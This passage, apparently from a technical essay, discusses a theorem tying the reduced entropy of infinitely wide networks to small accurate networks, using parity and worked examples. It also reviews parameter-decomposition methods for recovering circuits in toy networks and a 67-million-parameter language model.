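In the abstract of an April 2026 talk, *ML, Mean Field Theory and complexity*, Vaintrob (2026) made a slightly stronger claim, describing an equivalence between infinite width and any width. The paper that followed in June covers only infinite and polynomial widths. At larger finite widths, averages over neurons fluctuate, and the proof would have to control the fluctuations on all 2ᵈ inputs at once. Vaintrob and Hänni leave this to a companion paper, which will also cover regularisation stronger than in the mean-field limit. Neither that paper nor a detailed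 response to the theorem seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### A small network forces low entropy

Suppose a network of width W, the teacher, already fits the target. To show that the reduced entropy is low, Vaintrob and Hänni find a region of the prior where wide networks imitate the teacher:

1. Divide the N neurons of each wide layer into W groups, and assign one of the teacher's neurons to each group.
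2. Require each neuron to match its teacher neuron in the combined weight it receives from each group, to within a small error ρ.
3. Leave all other combinations of weights as the prior draws them.

Without the error ρ and the random leftovers, this is the same duplication that turned four weights into 400 in the ten-copies example. Exact copies won't work here because they have a prior probability of zero. The effects of the random leftovers almost cancel, because neurons in the same group have nearly the same activation and the leftover weights from each group add up to zero.

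For each neuron, at most d + W + 1 numbers have to be right, not counting the bias: up to d weights from the input, W combined weights from the groups, and one outgoing weight. Each number adds about ln(1/ρ) nats, plus a term that depends on its size. With 20 input bits, a teacher of width 50 and an error ρ of 0.001, the total is 71 × 6.9, or about 490 nats per neuron, before adding the terms for size. This figure is the same whether the network's width is 10,000 or ten million. If ρ is small enough, at least half the networks in the region are accurate, so the region's probability gives an upper limit on the reduced entropy.

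The limit can be far too high. In the network with constant activations, for example, a teacher of width 1 has a single outgoing weight of 1. Requiring every outgoing weight in the wide network to lie between 0.8 and 1.2 gives a complexity of 2.3 nats per neuron. The true value is 0.32, because only the average outgoing weight has to be right.

### Low entropy yields a small network

The other half of the proof starts with an infinitely wide network and randomly samples its neurons. For a single hidden layer, this is like an opinion poll. If all activations and outgoing weights lie between −1 and 1, a standard bound shows that, with 99% probability, about 3,800 sampled neurons reproduce the output to within 0.1 on all of the roughly one million 20-bit strings. There are about a million times as many 40-bit strings, but the same accuracy on all of them takes only about 6,600 neurons, because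 the chance of a large error on any one input falls exponentially with the sample size.

Deeper networks are harder because each neuron reads from infinitely many others, and what the network has learned could be spread across a huge number of weak directions. Vaintrob and Hänni show that in a network with low reduced entropy, this doesn't matter for the output. The eigenvalues of each layer's kernel measure how strongly the layer varies along different directions. They add up to at most 1, so at most 100 directions can have an eigenvalue of 0.01 or more, however wide the layer is.

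Directions above the cutoff λ₀ are active, and the proof rebuilds them from the sampled neurons. The other directions are lazy, and the proof replaces the trained network's components along them with fresh noise from the prior. This replacement changes the average activation of a neuron on any input by at most c√λ₀, where c measures how strongly the loss affects the lazy directions. Low reduced entropy ensures that c is at most polynomial. If c is 1, a cutoff of 0.0001 limits the change to 0.01 and leaves at most 10,000 active directions.

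We can't simply delete the lazy directions, because the network may need the noise they add, even though it doesn't need the noise's particular values. Suppose a neuron uses a ReLU that levels off at 1, and its active directions add up to 0. Its activation is 0 without noise but averages 0.32 with noise of standard deviation 1, and the next layer may rely on that average. Under stronger regularisation than in the mean-field limit, the noise becomes too weak to matter, which makes the proof easier.

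Vaintrob and Hänni replace the infinite network's layers with finite ones, one at a time, working backwards from the output. The error grows by a polynomial factor per layer, so at fixed depth a polynomial number of neurons keeps it small. The resulting network stays close to the infinite one on every input, not just on average.

A model with one active direction illustrates the split after learning. *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network* (Mainali, 2026) works through an analysis by Rubin and collaborators of a network whose target depends on a single direction of the input. The hidden weights start with no preferred direction. After learning, some groups of neurons line up with the direction that the target depends on, which adds a rank-one term to the covariance of the hidden weights. In the original analysis, this change accompanies an abrupt improvement on new inputs.

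### Parity

A small network can compute the parity of d bits by counting the ones. For four bits, it needs one hidden neuron that detects at least one 1, another that detects at least two, and so on up to four. Adding the first and third activations and subtracting the second and fourth gives 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number. The same method needs 1,000 neurons for 1,000 bits, although a table of all the inputs would have about 10³⁰¹ rows. Parity therefore has polynomial reduced entropy, and by the theorem a mean-field network can learn it from polynomially many examples, even at infinite width.

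The kernel limit can't do this if the relevant bits aren't known in advance. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of 40 bits. There are about 10¹² subsets, and their parities are all uncorrelated. With n training examples, a kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of n functions that don't depend on the labels. Averaged over the possible subsets, such a sum can account for at most n/2⁴⁰ of the target's variance, which is less than one part in a million for a million examples. The unknown subset is no obstacle for a mean-field network, because the small counting network can give the irrelevant bits a weight of zero.

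*Infinite width MLPs as an ensemble prior* gives a similar estimate for other circuits. In the kernel limit, some of the infinitely many random neurons already compute the right answer, but the amount of data needed before they dominate grows as 2ᶜ, where C is the circuit's complexity. If C is 30, that is about a billion examples.

Ordinary training by gradient descent can fail to reach a solution that the posterior favours, and parity is an example. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* introduces the slides of a talk by Hänni on the theorem. A reader asked whether networks a few thousand neurons wide could now learn the parity of 1,000 bits, and Hänni answered that they could with Bayesian learning but not with gradient descent.

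Gradient descent does better when the target includes intermediate steps. In the version Vaintrob described in the same discussion, a network with four input bits must output the parity of the first pair, the second pair, and all four. Kernel methods still need exponentially many examples or exponential time, but ordinary training works in practice. Vaintrob's collaborator Sergey Alexeev has trained such networks on up to 16 bits. The 16-bit networks first learned the parities of 4 and 8 bits in early layers and then combined them. Their behaviour also seemed to stabilise as the width increased, though slowly. This evidence is preliminary, but it comes from networks trained by gradient descent and points to the kind of width-independence the conjecture requires.

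### What the theorem assumes

The inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and the networks are fully connected. Activation functions must be bounded, which excludes the ReLU but allows a version that levels off at a high value. Vaintrob considers most of these conditions cosmetic, but the bound on activations prevents a few specialised neurons from dominating an infinitely wide layer.

The restriction to Bayesian learning is more serious, as parity shows. *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* argues that conditioning the prior on the data is typically completely different from gradient descent, because gradient descent searches locally. Vaintrob is more optimistic and is discussing with Hänni a version of the theorem for gradient-based training.

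For large language models, the theorem's biggest limitation is depth. Its exponents grow in proportion to the number of layers. If each layer contributed a factor of 100, two layers would give 10,000 neurons, but ten would give 10²⁰. Vaintrob admits that the bounds for deep networks are only of theoretical interest. A further condition, related to Linsefors and Bushnaq's work on packing circuits into a network, might remove the dependence on depth. It would in effect require networks to correct small errors around each data point, and researchers have seen language models do something like this.

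The theorem doesn't preserve depth either, so it can't distinguish shallow circuits from deep ones of similar size. Vaintrob and Hänni therefore don't present it as an equivalence with any class of logic circuits, although they find the comparison suggestive.

### Two limits in opposite orders

Reduced entropy and the local learning coefficient (LLC) both describe how hard it is to hit the set of accurate networks, but their definitions involve limits taken in different orders. We get the reduced entropy by fixing the tolerance and letting the width go to infinity, and the LLC by fixing the network and letting the tolerance go to zero.

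We can compare the two in the network with constant activations. The table gives the total price in nats at different widths and tolerances.

| Width | ε = 0.04 | ε = 4 × 10⁻⁴ | ε = 4 × 10⁻⁶ | ε = 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 324 | 485 | 502 | 505 |
| 100,000 | 32,006 | 48,027 | 49,807 | 49,987 |

Down the first column, each entry divided by the width approaches the reduced entropy of 0.32. In the last column, the same ratio approaches 0.5. The LLC describes the growth along a row, where each hundredfold reduction in the tolerance eventually adds ½ ln 100, or 2.3 nats. The coefficient ½ is the LLC, and it is the same at every width because only one combination of the weights, their average, has to be precise.

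The complexity follows the LLC's law only once √ε is well below 1/N, so each tenfold increase in width requires a tolerance a hundred times smaller. At width 10, it already follows the law at the second tolerance, but the last reduction in tolerance still adds 2.9 nats at width 1,000 and 180 nats at width 100,000. For a wide network at a realistic tolerance, the reduced entropy is much more informative. At width 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.04, multiplying the reduced entropy by the width gives 320 nats, close to the true value of 324.

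The two measures also differ in that the LLC depends on how many directions the data constrain, while the reduced entropy depends on how far the neurons have to move from the prior. If we change the target from 1 to 0.5, the LLC stays at 1/2 because the average still has to be precise. At very small tolerances, the reduced entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.125 because the outgoing weights have to shift only half as far.

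Under the conjecture, the width is effectively infinite for each circuit and some error is allowed, so the reduced entropy takes the limits in the required order. The LLC does not always have an infinite-width value. For the duplicated circuit with smooth nonlinear neurons, it was one more than the number of copies, so it grew without limit as copies were added.

### One function, several algorithms

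Reduced entropy passes the first two of the five tests for a measure of complexity because it depends only on the function that the network computes. Duplicating neurons or rewriting the weights in other coordinates doesn't change that function.

For the same reason, the reduced entropy doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. Suppose two algorithms compute the same function, and their prior probabilities at width N are about e⁻³ᴺ and e⁻⁵ᴺ. At width 1,000, the second probability is smaller than the first by a factor of e²⁰⁰⁰, so the reduced entropy is 3 nats per neuron. If training produces the second algorithm, the reduced entropy describes an algorithm that the network doesn't use. We could instead take the negative log of the prior probability of the region around the trained weights and divide it by the width, but the theorem wouldn't cover this local version of the measure.

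The value also depends on the prior. In the network with constant activations, halving the prior's standard deviation raises the reduced entropy from 0.32 to 1.28. Researchers can choose such settings freely. For example, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the prior over functions in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by moving networks between an ordered and a chaotic regime.

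The dependence on the prior matters for a circuit in a large network because circuits regularise one another. Suppose a circuit shares the weight norm with 99 similar ones, and we represent this by dividing the prior's variance by 100. The circuit's measured complexity then rises from 0.32 to 32 nats per neuron, although it computes the same thing. We can avoid this by measuring every circuit under one agreed prior, but then the measure no longer reflects the conditions in which the circuit developed.

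The third test, whether the measure can be applied to part of a network, is harder to pass. The theorem assumes that all bit strings are equally likely, but a circuit in a language model receives activations from other circuits, and their distribution can change when the rest of the network changes. Singular learning theory also assumes a fixed distribution. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives an error bound for Bayesian learning that also holds when the test inputs come from a different distribution. Reduced entropy would be easier to apply to parts of a network if it had a comparable result.

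### Why the theorem can't find a boundary

The theorem connects reduced entropy to the width of the narrowest accurate network only up to a polynomial. Suppose the connection were fairly tight, with the reduced entropy always between the cube root of that width and its cube. A circuit of width 10 would then have a reduced entropy between about 2 and 1,000. Two such circuits side by side form a network of width 20, with a reduced entropy between about 3 and 8,000. The ranges overlap so much that we couldn't tell whether merging the circuits raises the total, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

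A sharper polynomial wouldn't solve the problem. The theorem separates families of targets with polynomial reduced entropy from those without, and joining two or even a thousand polynomially simple circuits gives a circuit that is still polynomially simple. The true division, the merged network and many wrong divisions are therefore equally acceptable by this standard.

Exact values would be more useful, but their sum doesn't identify the true division into circuits. If the network with constant activations has a second output, with its own outgoing weights and the same target, the two outputs are independent circuits, each with a complexity of 0.32 nats per neuron. Measured as one circuit, they have a complexity of exactly 0.64 nats per neuron, so merging them doesn't change the total.

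Splitting a circuit further can lower its total complexity. At a very small tolerance, a constant output of 1 has a complexity of 0.5 nats per neuron. If we write it as the sum of two pieces that each output 0.5, each piece has a complexity of 0.125, for a total of 0.25. Ten pieces that each output 0.1 total only 0.05. The pieces are meaningless, but the total keeps falling because complexity grows with the square of the shift. Adding a penalty of more than 0.25 nats for each piece would keep the circuit whole, but the theory doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

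## Can a complexity penalty recover circuits that are known to exist?

A complexity penalty can recover known circuits in small networks if it counts only the parts that each input uses. Penalising the total complexity of all the parts does not favour the true division, whether we measure complexity by weights, rank or reduced entropy. Parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, instead penalises complexity separately for each input. It trains parameter components to be faithful and simple, with few used per input. Two later versions kept these three goals but changed the definition of "simple".

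### Charging each input for what it uses

The first version, attribution-based decomposition, trains the components with three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
- For the minimality loss, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for a given input. It then runs the network with only the most important components and compares the output with the original.
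- The simplicity loss penalises the rank of the matrices in the components that the input uses.

Braun and colleagues derive the last two from description length. Suppose we want to tell someone which components the network used on one input, and how strongly. With C components, naming one takes log₂ C bits. Stating a strength takes α bits, and a component of rank r needs r strengths because it consists of r rank-one parts. The message for one input therefore has a length of

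Σ (α × rank + log₂ C)

where the sum runs over the active components, and "rank" is the total over all of a component's matrices. The message doesn't include the components' weights, so it is much shorter than a full description of the circuits.

This formula determines when to merge two circuits. Suppose each has rank 1, their sum has rank 2, and every input uses exactly one of them. If they are separate components, the penalty for each input counts a rank of 1. If they are merged, it counts a rank of 2, although each input still needs only half of the merged component. The total rank is 2 either way, so it gives no reason to separate them. The penalty favors separating them because different inputs use them, and rank determines only the size of the penalty.

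The bits needed to name components have the opposite effect. The table gives the average number of bits per input for two rank-one circuits, each of which the network uses on 10% of inputs. There are 1,024 components, so each name takes 10 bits, and each strength takes 5 bits.

| When the network uses the two circuits | Separate (bits) | Merged (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same input | 3.0 | 4.0 |
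| Together half the time | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Always together | 3.0 | 2.0 |

In general, merging two equally common rank-one circuits shortens the message if they share more than 2α/(2α + log₂ C) of their inputs. The threshold is 50% when α is 5 bits and 90% when α is 45 bits. At α = 0, the message is shortest when the whole network is a single component, and if α is very large, every component ends up with rank 1. Braun and colleagues treat α as a setting for the resolution of the decomposition. Description length therefore gives the formula for the threshold, but the researcher still has to choose α.

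Gradient descent can't minimise rank directly, because rank jumps from one whole number to the next. The method instead penalises the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power p. As p approaches zero, this sum approaches the rank, but the main experiments used a p of 0.9 or 1. With p at 0.9, a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 scores 7.35, which is close to the sum of the singular values (8) and far from the rank (4). The penalty used in these experiments therefore depended on a circuit's strength as well as the number of directions it needs.

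### Pieces of rank one

In the first version, every component took as much memory as the network itself. The method also worked only for a narrow range of settings, and its gradients were often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so the method can still separate circuits in superposition. Because every subcomponent has rank one and belongs to a single matrix, the method no longer needs the simplicity loss. The remaining complexity penalty favors using as few subcomponents as possible on each input.

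Small auxiliary networks learn to predict each piece's importance for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and trains the result to match the original output. A piece with importance 1 is unchanged, while a piece with importance 0 may be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. A penalty on the importances pushes them towards zero.

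The random multipliers rule out decompositions that act as lookup tables without explaining how the network works. To build one, we could invent a small set of weights for each input, chosen to give the right output on its own, and add a last component equal to the network's weights minus all the invented ones. These components would add up exactly to the network's weights, and each input would need only one of them. But random multipliers partly switch on the weights invented for other inputs, which ruins the output.

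The same requirement discourages needless copies. If we split a piece into two identical halves, every input that needed the original needs both halves, and the penalty doubles.

### A penalty on frequent use

Counting the rank-one pieces each input needs can also fail to separate two circuits. Suppose both circuits write to the same neurons, in the direction u, but read from different directions, a and b. Their matrices are uaᵀ and ubᵀ, and the sum is u(a + b)ᵀ, which also has rank 1. If no input uses both circuits, an input needs one piece whether we merge them or not.

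| Two rank-one circuits | Rank per input, separate | Rank per input, merged | Cheaper by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different inputs, sum of rank 2 | 1 | 2 | Separate |
| Same inputs, sum of rank 2 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Different inputs, sum of rank 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 64 rank-one circuits share layers of 21 neurons. The circuits fall into groups of eight with the same starting or target neurons, and only one circuit is active at a time. A penalty on rank and on the number of pieces used per input is then no higher for eight merged pieces than for the 64 separate circuits. The researchers saw signs of the same problem in practice, where some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming signal was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

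Their method, adversarial decomposition, therefore adds a penalty on frequent use. If s is the number of positions in a batch of text where the network needs a piece, the penalty for that piece is roughly

s log₂(1 + s)

Suppose a merged piece contains two circuits and is needed at 1,000 positions, 500 for each circuit. Its penalty is about 9,970 bits. If we separate the circuits, their penalties add up to about 8,970 bits, which saves one bit per use. In the example with 64 circuits, dividing a piece into its eight circuits would save about three bits per use.

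The logarithm can be justified in terms of description length. Rounding a piece's weights causes a small error each time the network uses the piece, so pieces used more often need more precise weights. If the loss rises with the square of the rounding error, a piece used four times as often needs one more bit per weight. A regular weight in the two-part code for the local learning coefficient (LLC) follows the same rule, with data points in place of uses. However, Bushnaq and colleagues say they found the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best choice.

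Suppose a network has one detector for closing brackets, which reads from separate directions for round and square brackets and responds the same way to both. Its matrix also has the form u(a + b)ᵀ, so splitting it in two lowers the penalty, even if the rest of the network never distinguishes the two kinds. The penalty also counts uses within a batch. If two rare circuits almost never occur in the same batch, separating them barely lowers the penalty, so the boundaries between circuits depend partly on the batch size.

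### Small networks with known answers

Braun and colleagues' simplest test uses a network that compresses five input features into two neurons and then reconstructs them. The true mechanisms are the five columns of its weight matrix, one per feature. Attribution-based decomposition found all five, whereas singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, could find at most two parts. On average, the learned columns had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones (1 would mean exactly the same direction), but they were about 11% too short. With 40 features and 10 neurons, they were about 6% too short. The researchers suspect that the simplicity penalty contributes to the shrinkage.

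A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs, so each neuron has to contribute to several of the functions. The researchers allowed 130 components, since some usually go unused during training, and the method found one for each function. When they switched off half the components at random but kept the ones responsible for the active inputs, the output usually hardly changed. It sometimes changed a lot, because some components also helped compute a second function.

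These errors depended on how many components the researchers let each input use. On average, one of the 100 input features was active at a time. When the researchers allowed an average of 1.28 components per input, the method spread some functions over several components. When they allowed an average of 1, more components contained two complete functions. To get the right answer, a researcher has to know roughly how many circuits an input uses, but for a real network that is one of the things we want to find out.

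Another version of the network split the 50 neurons between two layers, and each function ran through both. The method again found the right components, but with more errors. Restricting each component to rank one in each layer removed nearly all of these errors, which supports the later switch to rank-one pieces.

The least successful test was a network that Braun and colleagues wrote by hand. It computes four trigonometric functions, using a separate set of ten neurons for each. Small changes in the settings led to very different decompositions, although separate circuits might be expected to be the easiest case. Even the best of many runs put some weights in the wrong component. The researchers suggest that a hand-written network may be harder to decompose than a trained one, and that the penalty may be too harsh on weights that are alone in their layer.

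The second explanation reflects the problem with adding up ranks across layers, because the same computation can have a higher total rank if a network spreads it over several layers. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that ignores such differences. They speculate that a variant of the weight-refined LLC, which measures a part of a network while the rest stays fixed, might work.

Stochastic decomposition recovered the known mechanisms in these test networks and in two more that the first method could hardly handle. One of the two had an extra matrix in its two-neuron hidden layer, and the other spread its functions over more layers. The researchers still had to group the pieces into whole mechanisms, which was easy because they already knew what the mechanisms were.

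*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the method to a two-layer transformer that performs induction. In each sequence, a special token appears twice, and the network has to predict what followed it the first time. To do this, the first layer marks the token that came after the special one, and the second layer finds this mark and copies the token. The decomposition had one piece in each query and key matrix and one in the first layer's value matrix, as expected from this mechanism. The second layer's value matrix, which carries the identity of the copied token, had 11 pieces, about five of them active at a time. Christensen and Smith think one direction isn't enough to tell 128 possible tokens apart.

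In the other test networks, the true mechanisms have rank 1 in each matrix or close to it, as the method assumes. Here, a step we would describe in one phrase, "copy the token", needs a higher rank, and we can't determine from the penalty on pieces whether the 11 pieces are one mechanism or 11 separate ones. Christensen and Smith also note that the right answer is difficult to establish even for toy transformers, and that their evidence comes mostly from ablations. When they ran the network with only the important pieces, its output was nearly unchanged, but the first layer's attention pattern differed noticeably from the original.

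### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues applied adversarial decomposition to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and neuron layers, but not the ones that translate between tokens and activations. The method could use up to 38,912 pieces. At the end of training, 9,972 were live (had an average importance above one in a million), and the model needed 205 of them at a typical position in the text. The 24 matrices have a maximum total rank of 18,432, so a typical prediction uses about 1% of it.

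The researchers measured how much of the model the pieces capture by comparing its loss when they kept or scaled down different pieces. They also expressed each loss as the share of training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces in the model | Loss | Share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
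| Unimportant pieces scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces the method marks as important for a prediction therefore do about as well as the original model did after an eighth of its training. With random scaling, the supposedly unimportant pieces are about half on, and the model predicts better than when they are off, as the third and fourth rows show. Many of these pieces must be useful, even if each contributes very little.

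Nobody knows the true circuits of this model, so the evidence that the pieces are real parts of it is indirect. One check is whether the number of live pieces depends on how many the method may use. The web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) reports runs with half, one, two and four times the original number of available pieces. The number of live pieces, the loss and the number of pieces per position all stayed flat. Transcoders, which imitate a layer with a larger set of learned features, kept finding more features as the researchers made them larger.

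This is good evidence that the method doesn't add unnecessary pieces just because it has room for them. But even the smallest run had room for about 19,000 pieces, nearly twice the number the main run used, so the limit never constrained the count much. The count could also be the same in every run and still be wrong, for example if the penalty always splits the bracket detector in two.

Another check is whether the pieces make sense. Many do. One responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Once the researchers ignored very low importances, a language model judge rated the pieces about as coherent as the features of transcoders trained in the usual way. This check can show that a piece has a recognisable role, but not that it is a whole circuit, because cutting a circuit in half could easily leave two halves with recognisable roles.

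### How much ablation should a decomposition survive?

If a piece is unimportant for a prediction, removing it should do no harm, whatever happens to the other unimportant pieces. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method also trains against an adversary that adjusts the unimportant pieces in gradient steps to do as much damage as possible. In the final test, the adversary had to use the same settings for all 128 passages in a batch.

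| Steps the adversary takes | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 20 steps, the damaged model typically gives a token about 44% of the probability that the original gives it. At 160 steps, its predictions are unrelated to the original's. Some combinations of "unimportant" pieces are therefore very important.

This is a serious problem if the method has overlooked real interactions between circuits, but it may be less serious if the adversary is exploiting noise. In a network with circuits in superposition, every inactive circuit adds a little noise, which mostly cancels out. An adversary can remove all the circuits whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise adds up and overwhelms the signal. Even a correct decomposition of such a network would fail this test. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore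 don't want complete robustness. They have no satisfactory answer to how much robustness is enough, but they think substantially more is achievable.

The choice of test strongly affects the size of a circuit. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". The web version reports two searches for the pieces behind this prediction. In the first, which removed everything else, six pieces were enough, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. Four of the pieces carry the information that a princess is female, and two respond to the verb. When the adversary controlled the pieces outside these six, the probability fell below 0.0005. The second search took the adversary into account and kept 150 pieces, which gave a probability of 0.443 under attack.

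Six pieces can produce the answer, but they don't prevent the rest of the model from producing a different one. The circuit has six pieces if it only has to be sufficient for the task, but around 150 if it has to work regardless of what the other circuits do. The second definition seems to fit the decomposition conjecture better, since the conjecture is that circuits are largely independent, but it also makes circuits look much less simple.

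### Grouping pieces into circuits

Each piece belongs to one matrix, but a circuit usually runs through several, so we have to group the pieces to get whole circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues do this after training, by looking for groups that shorten the description of which pieces are active. As in the first version of the method, two pieces belong together if the network uses them together often enough, and a setting α determines how often is enough. The researchers did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis because the single pieces were usually clear enough.

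Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compares ten ways of grouping the pieces of a decomposed network. The experiment, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used 20 published decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance, grouping pieces by how often the network needs them together scored 0.99, while grouping them by the similarity of their effects on the output scored −0.01. The result is impressive, but Mayner gave every method the correct number of groups, which we wouldn't know for a real network.

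This result also doesn't hold everywhere. On 27 artificial decompositions with planted groups, grouping pieces by joint use did no better than chance, while grouping them by similar effects on the output scored 0.36. Joint use can only reveal a group if its pieces turn on and off together across the data, and in these examples they did not.

Mayner then tested the language model, which has no known groups to compare with. Sorting its pieces into 1,024 groups by joint use preserved the model's predictions better than two gradient-based alternatives. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the groups most relevant to the word "her" alone restored almost all of the word's log-probability, while those from the alternatives restored almost none. However, removing the joint-use groups also did more damage to unrelated predictions, so some of them may combine several circuits.

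This approach can't avoid two kinds of mistake. Two independent circuits look like one if the training text always requires both at the same time, and the parts of a single circuit look separate if they are active at different positions. Induction, one of Vaintrob's main examples of a circuit, could therefore be split into several parts, because its query for the earlier token and the key that matches it are active at different positions. The grouping method of Bushnaq and colleagues compares only pieces at the same position.

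### Decomposing only what matters

A full decomposition also finds thousands of pieces that are irrelevant to a given question. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (ICML 2026), Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the part of a network that handles chosen inputs, which can range from a single prompt to a large subtask. One high-rank component covers everything else. They extracted a submodel that handles only CSS, the language for styling web pages, from a four-block transformer, using about 7% of the computation needed for the model's published decomposition. In a 12-block transformer, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible side effects on other inputs.

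The edits are encouraging evidence that the components do what the researchers think they do. But targeting reintroduces a problem with pruning, because the researcher's choice of inputs determines the outer boundary and the complexity penalty only divides what lies inside it. The catch-all component doesn't have to be simple, so a successful targeted decomposition shows that some circuits are simple, not that the whole network consists of such circuits.

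Chrisman and colleagues decompose the loss landscape instead of the weights. For each input, they use the output for some other input as a reference and compute the gradient of the distance between the two outputs with respect to the weights. They then look for a set of low-rank directions in weight space that can reconstruct each gradient using only a few directions. A direction that affects the output for some inputs but not others is a candidate circuit.

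For the network with five features and two neurons, this gave five directions that were almost parallel to the true ones. Moving the weights along each direction mainly changed the output for the matching feature. The reconstructed gradients were off by 19%, which the researchers attribute to interference when several features are active at once.

But the researchers had fixed the complexity in advance by telling the method to look for five directions of rank 1. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover the circuits when its user already knows how many there are and how simple they should be. The directions also don't have to add up to the network's weights, and they have no natural sign or length. They show where a circuit lies in weight space but not how much of each weight belongs to it, so they are hard to use as shares of the network.

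### Do these experiments test width-independence?

None of them does so directly. The live count stayed flat when the method was given more pieces for the same network. The language model had only one width, 3,072 neurons per layer.

In theory, the penalties should pass this kind of test. When we duplicate the neurons on both sides of a matrix, the vectors u and v in a rank-one piece uvᵀ get longer, but the piece still has rank 1. It is needed for the same inputs as before, so the number of pieces per input and the penalty on frequent use stay the same. For example, in the circuit with ten copies of every neuron, two pieces are enough to describe the matrix both before and after copying.

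When networks are trained, however, a wider network may learn extra circuits as well as wider versions of the circuits a narrower one learns. The live count could then rise with width even if every circuit stays equally simple. A fair test would have to fix the task and compare one circuit at a time.

The closest thing to such a comparison is a pair of networks that Braun and colleagues trained to compute 100 functions. One had a single layer of 50 neurons, and the other had two layers of 25. The method found components for the individual functions in both networks, although the second network's layers were half as wide. But the second network had the same total number of neurons, and because it had twice as many layers, a component could have up to twice the total rank.

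The superposition construction of Linsefors and Bushnaq would allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could pack the same small circuits into networks of several widths, decompose each network without using the known answer, and check whether each decomposition recovers the same circuits with the same measured complexity.
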